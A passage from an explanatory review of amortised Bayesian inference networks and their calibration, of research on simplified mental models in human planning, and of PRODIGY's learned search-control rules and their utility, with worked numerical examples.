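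The network handled only 98 mouse data sets, about 1% of the total, badly enough to need MCMC, but these took 26 of the 37 minutes. Making the network reliable on a few more data sets would therefore save far more time than making it faster. Starting MCMC from the network's rejected answers shortened the warm-up on the extreme-value and human decision problems, but not on the other two.

The first check rejects some data sets unnecessarily and accepts some poor answers. It rejected 481 (4.8%) of the yes-or-no data sets, although all came from the training distribution. This is close to the 5% that the threshold rejects by design. The second error is more serious, and it occurs because a data set can lie near the centre of the simulations and still get an inaccurate posterior. Li and colleagues recommend sending every data set to the reweighting step when accuracy matters. At the speed they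 measured for the mouse data, reweighting everything would take about 26 minutes instead of 4, plus MCMC for any further failures.

Both fallbacks need a likelihood that the program can compute. For a simulator without one, only the first check is available.

### Observations unlike the training simulations

Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, show how badly a network can do on unfamiliar data. They trained one on 1,024 simulations of a simple problem with ten unknown quantities, each with a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each observed once with noise of variance 1. The exact posterior variance of each quantity is 1/2, whatever the observations are. But when the observed values were around 2 or higher, where the network had the least training, its posterior variance fell to about zero,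 making its answers far too confident.

More simulations from the same model do little to fix this, since few of them fall in the unfamiliar region. Real data do fall there, but ordinary training can't use them because nobody knows the true parameters behind them. Mishra and colleagues get round this with self-consistency training, which relies on a simple property of Bayes' rule. If a posterior is correct, dividing p(x, z) by it gives the same number for every z, namely p(x). For the correct posterior after the coin lands heads,

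0.4/0.8 = 0.09/0.18 = 0.01/0.02 = 0.5

The network that ignored the flip gave ratios of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 instead. Because these differ, we can tell that its posterior is wrong without knowing which coin it was. Self-consistency training adds a penalty for how much the logarithms of these ratios vary on real observations.

Adding 32 observations resembling real data to the training made the network's posteriors in the ten-quantity problem almost exact, even for values further out than any it had trained on. Adding only four clearly improved them. In a more realistic test, Mishra and colleagues modelled yearly changes in air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States. The standard network was very inaccurate for many countries. After self-consistency training on data from eight of them, its results closely matched those from MCMC for all but one.

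Unlike refining a single answer, this adds computation only during training, so later answers are as fast as before. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) uses the same penalty to keep training a network as new real data arrive.

Mishra and colleagues prove that only the correct posterior minimises the penalty, but the proof assumes a known likelihood. If a second network has to learn the likelihood, the two networks can also minimise the penalty with a useless solution in which the posterior equals the prior and the likelihood is the same for all parameters. The method therefore has to keep the ordinary training on simulations alongside the penalty. In the experiments, the penalty still helped with a learned likelihood, but the posteriors were less accurate than with a known one.

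### Overconfidence and calibration tests

Networks can also be overconfident about familiar observations. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested several inference methods on seven simulators, ranging from a toy problem to gravitational waves from merging black holes. For each simulated observation, they found the smallest region containing, for example, 95% of the posterior probability, and checked whether the true parameters were inside it. Over thousands of observations, the true parameters should be inside the region 95% of the time. If they are inside less often, the posteriors are too narrow.

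Hermans and colleagues found that every method they tested was overconfident on at least one problem. This happened more often with few simulations, but using many did not always prevent it. The result is a little surprising for networks trained on simulated pairs, since Li and colleagues expect insufficient training to make these networks' posteriors too wide. Their reason is that the score heavily penalises a network for giving almost no probability to the true value. That may usually happen, but these tests show that one can't rely on it.

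Hermans and colleagues consider posteriors that are too narrow much more harmful than ones that are too wide. A scientist who wrongly rules out the true value may misdirect a whole line of research, while one who fails to rule out a false value can still do so later. The argument is weaker for an agent that must act immediately, since a posterior that is too wide can also lead to a bad choice.

Amortisation greatly reduces the computation needed for testing. A trained network can answer thousands of test questions almost instantly, while a non-amortised method has to repeat its entire procedure for each observation. In this study, testing an amortised method on the common benchmarks took about 200 days of processor time on average, compared with 2,800 for a non-amortised one.

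A related test, simulation-based calibration, ranks the true value among draws from the posterior. If the posteriors are right, every rank is equally likely. If they are too narrow, the true value falls above or below nearly all the draws too often, which makes a histogram of the ranks U-shaped (*Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference*, 2026). That paper tested a network for a damped oscillator on 200 simulated cases and found slight overconfidence for all three parameters. With only 200 cases, perfectly calibrated 90% intervals could easily contain the true value 86% to 94% of the time, so small errors are hard to measure. Larger errors are easier to see. *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025) reports mild overconfidence for some parameters of its model and significant overconfidence for two others.

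A network can pass these tests and still be of little use. One that ignores the data and returns the prior has perfect coverage, so Li and colleagues also check whether a network's estimates follow the true values. Coverage is also averaged over many observations, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing calibration around the data the researcher has. Li and colleagues point out that this requires new simulations for every data set and a network trained on inputs twice as large.

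To reduce overconfidence, Hermans and colleagues averaged the posteriors of five separately trained networks, which consistently raised coverage, but not always enough. They also suggest relabelling the regions. If regions labelled 98% contain the true value 95% of the time, the researcher can use them as the 95% regions. This corrects coverage on average but doesn't make any single posterior more accurate.

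Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, changes the training with a method called balancing, which favours posteriors that are either well calibrated or too wide. For simulators too slow to provide much training data, Delaunoy instead uses Bayesian neural networks, which account for uncertainty about the network's weights.

### When the model is wrong

Calibration tests can't show that a model is wrong, because the same model generates the test data. Real data may contain recording errors, effects of causes the model omits, or kinds of behaviour that the simulator never produces.

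A wrong model is a problem for any method of inference, but Kühmichel and colleagues explain why it is worse for networks. When MCMC works properly, it returns the posterior implied by the assumed model, however badly that model describes the world. A network given data that its simulator could not have produced may return a distribution that doesn't follow from the model by Bayes' rule. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) likewise describes how a wrong model can make even exact Bayesian intervals unreliable, and how the network's extrapolation makes the problem worse.

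Self-consistency training and the fallback to MCMC address only the network's error in approximating the posterior of the assumed model. That posterior may itself be misleading. For example, *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) shows that when 10% of the data are outliers on one side, a method with a learned likelihood gives badly distorted estimates of scale and skewness. The paper's method replaces the usual likelihood with a weighted measure of fit that limits the influence of outliers.

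Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, keep the trained network unchanged and adjust its input. For each query, they look for summary numbers whose predicted data best match the real data, and feed these to the network. This reuses all the earlier training and adds little computation per query. Kühmichel and colleagues describe another option, which is to include outliers in the training simulations. This loses some accuracy on clean data but gives much better results on contaminated data.

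Mishra and colleagues object that these robust methods estimate something other than the posterior of the model the researcher specified. Whether that is a fault depends on how much the researcher trusts the model. Someone testing a precise theory may want its exact consequences, while someone who knows that the sensors sometimes fail has good reason to prefer an answer that allows for those failures.

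When real measurements of the hidden parameters are available, they can help correct for the difference between simulated and real data. Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration*, use a small set of them to do this. Senouf (2025), in *Inductive Domain Transfer in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*, builds the correction into a single trained network, which does as well or better and doesn't need the simulator when answering. But in many fields the parameters can't be measured directly, which is why researchers want to infer them. *Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference*, a review of recent work, still describes wrong models as a critical challenge for these networks.

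Researchers can make some changes to a model without retraining the network. Like CogFormerV2 in the first section, the networks that Kühmichel and colleagues describe can be trained across a range of modelling choices, such as the width of the prior. The researcher then supplies the specific choice as an extra input.

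## Simplified mental models and the cost of changing them

An inference network answers questions about a model that a researcher has already chosen. A person crossing a cluttered room must also choose the model. It could include every chair, cable and cup, but most of them don't affect the route, and each one gives the person more to think about. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) use "construal" to mean a model that keeps only some details of a task.

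A good construal makes planning easier, but finding one takes work. People can avoid that work by reusing an earlier construal, though it may leave out something that now matters.

### Choosing which details to keep

Ho and colleagues treat a task as a collection of causes and effects, and a construal as any subset of them. In a living room, one effect is that pulling the coffee table moves it, and another is that walking into the couch stops you. Someone whose construal contains the table but not the couch may plan to drag the table backwards, and then stumble over the couch. Planning was easy, but the plan was bad. The value of a construal c therefore has to depend on how its plan turns out in the real room:

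value of c = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan according to the construal, U(π_c) is the utility of following that plan in the real task, and |c| is the number of details in the construal. Value-guided construal means choosing the subset of details with the highest value.

A small maze shows how this works:

| · | · | B | · | · |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | · | A | · | Goal |
| · | · | · | · | · |
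| · | · | · | · | C |

A walker moves up, down or sideways, one square at a time, on a grid with obstacles A, B and C. Each move reduces utility by 1, and so does each obstacle included in the construal. A walker who tries to enter an obstacle stays put and, because the plan doesn't change, keeps trying forever. Ho and colleagues discount later moves slightly, so never arriving has a utility of about −100. The other figures here ignore the discount.

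| Obstacles in the construal | What happens in the real maze | Utility | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The walker goes straight ahead and gets stuck at A | −100 | −100 |
| A | Half the time the walker goes above A and gets stuck at B; otherwise the walker goes below and arrives in 6 moves | −53 | −54 |
| A and B | The walker goes below A and arrives in 6 moves | −6 | −8 |
| A, B and C | The same | −6 | −9 |

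None of the other four subsets has a value above −55, so the best construal contains A and B. It includes B even though the best route passes on the other side of A, because a walker who doesn't know about B may go the wrong way. C never affects the route, so including it only adds to the cost.

### What people remember about a maze

Ho and colleagues tested whether people's construals look like this. In their first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 mazes of 11 by 11 squares. Every maze had the same walls in the centre and seven obstacles that changed from maze to maze. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The obstacles that value-guided construal would include were mostly the ones people reported noticing.

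People could also have noticed obstacles just because they lay near their path. Ho and colleagues therefore designed mazes with obstacles that affected the choice of route but lay far from the best one. In the lecture *Making Sense of Intelligence, both natural and artificial*, Mark Ho compares these obstacles to a truck blocking a distant bridge. Participants had to plan in advance because the obstacles disappeared once they started moving. Afterwards, 78 people saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. Value-guided construal predicted how often they were right and how confident they were.

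Two control groups answered the same memory questions without having planned anything. In one, 88 people looked at the same patterns for as long as the planners had, while doing an unrelated task. In the other, 80 people followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along the route an earlier participant had taken. Value-guided construal still helped predict the planners' memory after Ho and colleagues accounted for what the control groups remembered.

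Ho and colleagues also compared value-guided construal with ten other predictors, including an obstacle's distance from the goal and how often an ordinary route-finding program ran into the obstacle. Value-guided construal was one of the two most useful predictors on each of nine measures of memory and attention. A more flexible version, in which the construal can change partway through a plan, explained 30% to 87% of the variation in people's average responses. Ho and colleagues tuned this version's settings separately for each measure, so these percentages are probably somewhat too high.

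### The regress

The experiments support value-guided construal as a description of which details people keep, but they don't explain how people identify those details. Filling in the utility column for the small maze requires trying each plan in the real maze, with all three obstacles, and anyone who can do that could have planned with all three obstacles from the start.

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, call this conclusion paradoxical. Scoring a construal exactly requires simulating the full environment, so searching for the best construal takes more computation than including everything in the model. This is the regress worry from resource rationality, applied to choosing a model.

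Ho and colleagues did not try to avoid this in their program, which planned with every one of the 2⁷ = 128 possible construals of a maze with seven obstacles. They say explicitly that this is not an account of what happens in people's heads. In the lecture, Ho suggests searching upwards from the empty construal, which would leave fewer construals to score if a small one turned out to be good enough. Scoring each one exactly would still require the real maze.

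Another solution is to learn from earlier tasks which details tend to matter, and use that to estimate a construal's value instead of computing it. Chen and colleagues object that such estimates don't carry over easily to new tasks, and propose a method that doesn't need them.

### Adding details just in time

In the just-in-time model, a person starts planning with almost nothing in mind and adds an object only when the imagined path is about to run into it. The starting construal contains little more than the moving object and the goal. The model then repeats four steps:

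1. **Simulate.** Imagine the next step. In a maze this means following the current plan for one square, and in a physics problem it means letting a ball move a little further.
2. **Look ahead.** Check the real scene just around the imagined position for anything in the way.
3. **Encode.** Add any such object to the construal. In a maze, also make a new plan from the current square.
4. **Forget.** Drop some objects at random. The longer an object has gone unused, the more likely the model is to drop it.

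In the small maze, the first plan goes straight ahead because the walker's construal contains no obstacles. The walker notices A on reaching the square before it, and plans again. Half the time the new plan goes below A, and the imagined walk ends after six moves with only A in the construal. Otherwise the plan goes above A, where the walker notices B, doubles back and arrives after eight moves with both obstacles in the construal. Without forgetting, the walker averages seven moves and 1.5 obstacles in the construal.

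A construal containing only A had a value of −54 in the table because the walker there could not revise the plan. When the walker can revise it, A is enough half the time. Chen and colleagues found the same on a larger scale. In randomly generated mazes, the just-in-time model held fewer objects on average than value-guided construal, and about half as many in one maze.

The method avoids the regress because it never compares construals. But the scene must stay in view so that the planner can check it at any moment. The method also works best when objects affect each other only at close range.

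### Comparing the two models with people

Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data from Ho and colleagues and ran additional experiments. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average responses to the obstacles.

| Experiment | Measure | Just-in-time | Value-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1C | Memory for obstacles | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Maze 1D | Which obstacles people uncovered while planning | 0.88 | 0.65 |
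| Maze 1E | The same, in other mazes | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Physics 2A | Memory for obstacles | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Physics 2B | Memory for obstacles chosen to separate the models | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The difference in experiment 1C is too small to settle much. The two models' predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with each other, so any data that fit one would fit the other quite well.

Experiments 1D and 1E are more informative about how planning unfolds. Obstacles were invisible until the participant moved the mouse over them, so the mouse movements recorded what each person had looked at. The just-in-time model fits this record much better than value-guided construal does. But the setting favors the just-in-time model, because value-guided construal assumes that the planner can take every obstacle into account, and these participants had to find the obstacles first.

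The physics experiments showed participants a picture of a ball above an array of obstacles. They predicted where the ball would land and then answered questions about where particular obstacles had been. In experiment 2A, with 220 people, the two models again made similar predictions. Chen and colleagues then designed experiment 2B around two kinds of obstacle for which the models make different predictions. The ball was certain to hit the first kind, but would have landed in the same place without it. The ball had about an even chance of hitting the second kind, but a hit would change where it landed.

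Value-guided construal leaves out the first kind of obstacle, which doesn't affect the answer, and keeps the second. The just-in-time model always includes the first kind, because the imagined ball always hits it, and includes the second about half the time. The 50 participants remembered the first kind better. Chen and colleagues had fitted both models to experiment 2A and left the settings unchanged, so neither model was fitted to these results. The −0.65 shows that people remember details that turn out to be irrelevant, which makes sense if finding out that they are irrelevant would take more effort than remembering them. It doesn't mean that value-guided construal is usually worse than guessing, since these obstacles were chosen to make the models disagree.

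To test whether people simply remember whatever they look at, Chen and colleagues gave another 100 people pairs of nearly identical scenes containing a teleporter, which moves the ball from an entrance to an exit. The two scenes in a pair had the entrance and exit swapped, so the ball would hit different obstacles. People remembered obstacles on the ball's path better than chance, with an average score of 69%, but did no better than chance on the others.

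The evidence is better for simulating, looking ahead and encoding than for forgetting. In the physics task, a forgetting rate of about zero fitted people's memory best, so the forgetting step seems to have added little.

Where something is also affects whether people notice it. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming, 2025) finds that spatial proximity affects which parts of a maze people can use in planning. People simplify a maze more easily when the position of the relevant parts matches how attention is naturally distributed, such as when they are on one side of the picture. This varies considerably from person to person, so a model fitted to average responses may describe some individuals poorly.

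### When each way of building a model pays

Chen and colleagues also asked which method is best once computation and memory have a price. They scored each method by

expected utility − α × computation − β × details held

The small maze shows what to expect. Suppose that each move and each detail held costs 1, and that planning has a price of its own. Value-guided construal makes one plan for each of the eight possible construals. The just-in-time walker plans two or three times, or 2.5 times on average. A walker who includes all three obstacles from the start plans once. The total costs are:

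| Price of making one plan | Value-guided | Just-in-time | All obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **8** | 8.5 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 8.8 | **8.75** | 9.1 |
| 1 | 16 | 11 | **10** |

Searching for the ideal construal is worthwhile if planning carries no penalty, but even a small penalty makes the just-in-time method better. When the penalty for planning is large compared with the penalty for memory, it is best to include everything and plan once, which avoids replanning at each surprise. Even with no planning penalty, the just-in-time method becomes the best of the three once the penalty for holding a detail in memory exceeds two moves.

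Chen and colleagues found much the same pattern in 40 randomly generated mazes, where they measured computation by the number of positions the planner examined. The just-in-time model scored highest at most combinations of penalties for computation and memory. Value-guided construal scored highest only when there was no penalty for computation and a small one for memory. Including everything scored highest when the penalty was large for computation and small for memory.

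The mazes were small, with five to ten objects, and nothing moved except the walker. Chen and colleagues expect that scenes with far more objects may require explicit limits on memory. People also knew from the start which object to follow, whereas in ordinary life they may fail to notice a moving object that matters.

### Two costs that make people rigid

All these calculations assume that the maze is unfamiliar. Someone who has just solved a dozen similar mazes already has a construal, and keeping it is often easiest.

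Psychologists have known since the 1940s that relying on a simplified mental model can go wrong. Karl Duncker gave people a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people never think of this because they see the box only as a container for the tacks. This is functional fixedness, the failure to see an unfamiliar use for a familiar object. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Ho points out that these people try other ideas, such as melting the candle onto the wall, and readily accept the right answer when they hear it, so they don't lack ideas or knowledge.

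In *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023) explain fixedness by the mental effort of holding details, as in value-guided construal, and of switching between ways of representing a problem. They tested this explanation in two online studies, with 377 and 294 people.

The mazes contained notched blocks. Participants could treat each block as solid, which is simpler, or keep track of the notches. They solved 12 training mazes and then 8 test mazes. For some participants, the notches were useless in the training mazes, so ignoring them was a sensible simplification. In the test mazes, the notches offered shortcuts.

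People tended to ignore the notches when they weren't useful, and many kept ignoring them after they became useful. According to figures in Ho's lecture, the type of training had a strong effect in the first study (coefficient −1.90, standard error 0.17). Behaviour also changed gradually from trial to trial, consistent with some people discovering the notches along the way.

Ho, Cohen and Griffiths then modelled each person as using one of two construals in each maze, "only blocks" or "blocks and notches". The second takes more mental effort to hold, and switching between them also takes effort. The model that included both kinds of effort best accounted for people's choices, including the poor ones. The effort of holding details also predicted how long people took to respond.

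The response times matter because a model can always reproduce people's persistence with an old construal by setting a high switching cost. Without the response times, that cost could be little more than a redescription of the persistence. Separate evidence also shows that switching takes effort. In *Task Switch Costs Scale with Dissimilarity between Task Rules*, Bustos and colleagues varied how similar two sets of rules were and found that response times depended on how dissimilar the rules were. They had predicted this, reasoning that a larger difference leaves more of the mental representation to update.

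The flexible version of value-guided construal from 2022 already included a modest cost of this sort. The cost counts each detail the planner adds, but not the details it keeps or drops. In the small maze, going from a construal of A and B to one of B and C would have a cost of 1, for adding C. Without such a cost, a planner would have no reason to avoid replacing the whole construal at every move.

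### When keeping an old construal is the better choice

Keeping a simplified model is often sensible. In the SPSP article, Ho gives the example of a pedestrian who comes to a large building. The building is a network of rooms and corridors, some of which might lead through to the next street. But people rarely walk through someone else's home to get to work, so treating the building as one solid block works nearly every time.

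A simple calculation shows where the line falls. The numbers are invented. Suppose that seeing the notches saves g moves per maze, that holding them in mind costs d per maze, and that switching costs s once. With n mazes still to come, switching pays if

n(g − d) > s

Suppose holding the notches in mind takes effort equal to d = 3 moves per maze, and switching to a construal that includes them takes a one-time effort equal to s = 6 moves. If the notches save four moves in every maze, switching gains one move per maze and breaks even after six mazes. A person with eight mazes left should switch, for a net gain of two moves, while a person with five left should keep the old construal. If the notches help in only every other maze, they save two moves per maze on average, which is less than d, so the person should keep the old construal however many mazes remain.

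By this standard, functional fixedness means keeping the old construal when the benefit of switching would outweigh the effort. Someone who ignores a four-move shortcut in each remaining maze is fixed in this sense if eight mazes are left, but is making the best choice if only five are left. The route through each maze is the same in both cases, so an experimenter must also estimate the effort and benefit of switching to tell them apart.

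The person in the maze has a harder problem, because they don't know g. To find out how much the notches would save, they would have to plan with them, which means adopting the construal they are trying to decide about, and this is the regress again. They also get no warning from using the old construal, because a route around solid blocks still reaches the goal and only takes longer. Duncker's participants at least knew their plans were failing, although the failure didn't show them which assumption to give up.

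Switching costs probably don't explain all cases of fixedness. *Functional fixedness in chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees that had used a tool to solve one problem were less efficient than a control group at solving another that required using the tool differently. The effect was still there nine months later. The chimpanzees had probably stored what the tool was for and retrieved this when they saw it again. A switching cost would require them to have kept the first problem actively in mind for all that time, which seems unlikely.

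### How past experience could guide a new construal

Stored experience can affect the choice of construal without supplying a whole one. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, give the example of ice on the road. A driver from North Dakota may have learned to look out for it, while one from southern California may have learned to ignore it. They represent this by adding a learned bias H to the value of each construal:

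probability of choosing c ∝ exp[value(c) + H(c)]

Suppose a driver has a bias of −10 against noticing any patch of ice. If including a patch would raise the value of the construal by 5, the net effect is −5, and the driver chooses the construal with the ice less than 1% of the time. If the patch lies next to a parked car and including it would raise the value by 30, the net effect is +20, and the driver almost always includes it. In a simulation by Banerjee and colleagues, a driver with a bias of −10 drove over one patch of ice but avoided a second, while a driver with a bias of −100 drove over both and risked hitting parked cars. A mild bias therefore causes mistakes mainly when little is at stake, but a strong one can be dangerous. The simulation doesn't measure how strong such biases are in people.

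Banerjee and colleagues also reuse computation to make planning faster. For more realistic traffic scenes, they take a neural network that has already learned to drive and hide some of the vehicles from it. The network immediately produces the plan for that construal, because most of the computation was done during training. Scoring the plans still requires many simulated drives through the full scene, so the regress remains. They keep this manageable by considering only construals with a single vehicle, so a scene with 15 vehicles has 15 construals.

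Chen and colleagues studied only unfamiliar scenes and left open how past construals guide new ones. They suggest that someone planning a route through their home town may start with a useful set of landmarks from earlier journeys, and that people in familiar places may combine this knowledge with looking ahead.

One natural way to combine them would be to start the just-in-time loop with yesterday's construal instead of an empty one. In the small maze, a walker who remembers A and B plans once and arrives in six moves. If each plan adds 0.1, the total cost is 8.1, compared with 8.75 for a walker who starts with an empty construal. If there is a new obstacle on the lower route, the walker will find it by looking ahead.

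But suppose someone has removed A. The walker still plans to go around it, and because the path below is clear, nothing prompts a new plan. The walker takes six moves where four would do, and will do the same tomorrow. Looking ahead reveals obstacles that are missing from the construal, but not that an obstacle in the construal is gone from the maze. A notch in a block that the walker remembers as solid is the same kind of change, so this kind of planner would show functional fixedness even if switching construals took no effort. To avoid it, the walker would sometimes have to check the old obstacles too, which takes extra effort.

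### Building a small model from general knowledge

Unlike a maze, many everyday problems don't put everything relevant in front of the planner. Suppose a friend tells you that Alice and Billy beat Carmen and David in a canoe race this morning, and asks who will win this afternoon. You may need to think about strength, effort, injuries or old oars, and you have to recall how these affect a race.

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, propose that people deal with such questions by building a small model for the occasion. Drawing on everything one knows would take far too much computation, and most of it would be irrelevant. If M is the small model, the hope is that

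P(answer | M) ≈ P(answer | problem, everything one knows)

They built a system that works this way. It uses a language model, Llama 3.1, to assemble M, and ordinary probabilistic inference to reason with it:

1. The language model translates the observations and questions into code. The code can mention quantities, such as a team's speed, that nothing has defined yet.
2. It writes out relevant background knowledge in English, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which quantities depend on which.
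3. It turns all this into a probabilistic program, which makes random choices in line with the background knowledge. Each run produces one possible tournament.
4. The system runs the program many times, discards the runs that contradict the observations, and reads the answers off the rest.

In the first two steps, the language model produces several candidates, scores them and keeps the best. In the third, the system accepts the first program that runs and returns results.

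Reasoning with even a small model can be slow. If one run in 200 agrees with the observations, collecting 1,000 usable runs takes about 200,000 attempts. Wong and colleagues collected 1,000 usable runs for each question in their first two experiments, but 500 in the third, where the models were more complex.

The experiments used short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. After each story, people answered eight questions, such as how strong an athlete was, how much effort they had made in one match, and who would win the next. In the first experiment, 78 people read a full explanation of how the relevant factors worked. In the second, 80 people read only a brief description and had to supply the rest. In the third, 20 people judged stories that included remarks from other participants, who had brought in new factors such as injuries and performance-enhancing drugs.

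The system's answers generally agreed with people's about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. They matched people's judgements better than the same language model did when it answered directly or reasoned step by step in words. This supports the idea that building an explicit model helps to reproduce human judgements. The comparison used only one language model, from 2024, and a newer one might do better without building an explicit model.

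The system deals with the regress much as an experienced person might. Its language model picks out relevant factors using patterns learned in training, instead of searching through possible models or calculating how much each factor would improve the answer. This can miss something relevant. A just-in-time planner can look at the maze again, but if a canoe-race model leaves out the old oars, its simulated races will give consistent answers and won't reveal the omission.

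Wong and colleagues also give the system some models to adapt. When the language model writes a program for tug-of-war, it sees finished programs for canoe racing and biathlon, along with two less similar examples, one about exam results and one about synchronised diving. But it writes a new program for every story and does not save the result, so a question about a second canoe race would start the whole process again. This takes more computation than reusing the first program, although it prevents a poor model of one race from carrying over to the next. Even so, a language model that has learned what boxes of tacks are usually for may leave their other uses out of every new program it writes.

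## Planning programs that store rules and old plans

Wong and colleagues' system discards each small model after answering the questions about it. Several planning programs of the 1980s and 1990s instead stored their results, some as rules for guiding later searches and some as whole plans. Researchers measured both the time these programs spent looking through their stores and the search they avoided, and sometimes found that the looking took longer than the avoided search would have.

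### How PRODIGY turned a search into a rule

Jaime Carbonell and Steven Minton designed PRODIGY, a general-purpose planning program, to study how learning affects a planner's performance. *Integrating Planning and Learning* (Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues, 1995) illustrates its planning with a drill press that must make a hole in a metal part. The press holds one bit at a time, and a twist drill can make the hole only after a spot drill has marked the place. PRODIGY works backwards from the goal to a six-step plan: mount the part, load the spot drill, mark the spot, remove the spot drill, load a twist drill, and drill the hole.

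As it searches, the planner repeatedly chooses which unfinished plan to work on, which goal to pursue, which action to use, and which objects to use it on, such as which of two twist drills. After a bad choice, such as loading the twist drill first, it has to undo a step or go back and try something else. A control rule is stored advice about one of these choices. The advice can be to select an option, reject one, or prefer one to another.

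PRODIGY first acquired such rules through explanation-based learning. *Explanation-based learning*, an article on the method, contrasts it with inductive learning, which finds what many examples have in common. An explanation-based program analyzes a single example, uses its existing knowledge to prove why the example turned out as it did, and keeps only the details used in the proof.

Zito-Wolf's *Book Review* (1991) of Minton's *Learning Search Control Knowledge* (1988) sets out the procedure. Chaudhry and Holder, in *An Empirical Approach to Solving the General Utility Problem in Speedup Learning*, give a rule about stacking blocks that shows how it works:

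1. PRODIGY looks back over a search and picks a decision worth learning from. Suppose three blocks are on a table and the goals are to have A on B and B on C. The planner puts A on B first, and then has to take it off again before it can move B.
2. PRODIGY proves why this choice caused trouble, using descriptions of the actions and of its own search procedure. A block can move only if nothing is on top of it, and the first move put A on top of B.
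3. The proof works for any three blocks, so PRODIGY replaces their names with variables. The rule becomes: if "X on Y" and "Y on Z" are both goals, pursue "Y on Z" first.
4. Raw rules tend to be long, so PRODIGY simplifies them, partly by using facts about the domain. If only blocks can be on top of other things, for example, a rule that tests whether X is on Y need not also test whether X is a block.
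5. PRODIGY monitors the rule on later problems and discards it if testing it takes more time than it saves.

Minton and Carbonell point out in *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules* that earlier programs of this kind had mostly learned from solutions. PRODIGY also learned from failures and from goals that interfere with each other, as in the tower. When a choice failed, PRODIGY created a rule to reject the same option in future. One such rule made the planner immediately abandon any goal of putting a block on top of itself.

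The method requires a complete and correct description of the domain, and every rule it produces follows from that description. In the terms of Dasgupta's dissertation, PRODIGY turns potential knowledge into realized knowledge. For instance, it could not learn from experience that a drill bit tends to break unless its description of the drill press already implied this.

### Which rules were worth keeping

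A planner has to test a rule at every decision where it might apply, including those where it turns out not to. This is the match cost. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, state the condition for a useful rule: its total benefits must exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. Chaudhry and Holder give the formula that PRODIGY used:

utility = (average savings × application frequency) − average match cost

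The average savings are the search time the rule saves when it applies. The application frequency is the probability that the rule applies when the planner tests it, and the average match cost is the time a test takes. Suppose a rule saves 50 milliseconds when it applies, applies in one test out of ten, and takes 3 milliseconds to test. Its utility is 50 × 0.1 − 3 = 2 milliseconds per test. If it applied in only one test out of twenty, its utility would fall to −0.5 milliseconds, and the planner would be faster without it.

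This is the break-even formula from the first section without the term for loss from errors. PRODIGY can omit that term because it proves its rules from a description assumed to be correct.

PRODIGY estimated a rule's utility in two stages. It first compared the time needed to match a new rule with the time the rule would have saved on the problem that produced it, and rejected the rule if the savings were smaller. One problem wasn't enough to estimate how often the rule would apply, so PRODIGY kept measuring the rules it accepted and dropped any whose utility turned out to be negative.

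Minton tested PRODIGY on several hundred randomly generated problems in three domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. The program learned rules from selected training problems, evaluated them in a settling phase, and then attempted test problems of gradually increasing complexity. It typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. These rules made it two to three times as fast, close to the speed-up from hand-written rules. The discarded rules were also correct deductions, but matching them took too long for the time they saved. The speed-up depended critically on both shortening the rules and checking their utility.

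Most of the useful rules came from failures and goal interactions. To explain this, Zito-Wolf cites Oren Etzioni's finding that it is hard to get effective control rules from recursive explanations, which apply the same reasoning repeatedly. At least in these domains, explanations of success tend to be recursive and explanations of failure don't. But Minton's book doesn't report how many rules of each type PRODIGY generated before the utility check, so successes may have produced fewer rules rather than worse ones.

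In two of the three domains, control rules also did better than macros, which are sequences of actions that a planner stores and treats as a single action. The comparison was not entirely fair to macros, because PRODIGY could represent a macro only as a series of preferences, which added a decision between each step and the next. The two methods also save different kinds of work, because control rules reduce the number of options at each decision while macros reduce the number of decisions.

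Zito-Wolf's main doubt is about the size of the speed-up. Suppose control rules reduce the options at each decision from three to two. For a problem with five decisions, the number of possible sequences falls from 243 to 32, a factor of about 8. With ten decisions, it falls from 59,049 to 1,024, a factor of about 58. The speed-up from good control rules should therefore grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but Minton's data showed a consistent factor of two to three and no clear exponential gain. Some individual problems in the book show exponential behaviour, and Zito-Wolf could not tell whether the discrepancy came from the tests, the way Minton presented the data, or PRODIGY itself. The cause matters for predicting how PRODIGY would do on larger problems, because a small constant speed-up could depend on details such as how efficiently the program evaluates its rules.

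The choice of training problems also affected the results. Minton arranged them from easy to hard because PRODIGY generated better explanations from simple problems. Complex ones led to rules too specific to be much use. A planner that has to learn from whatever problems come up may therefore gain less.

### More rules can make a planner slower

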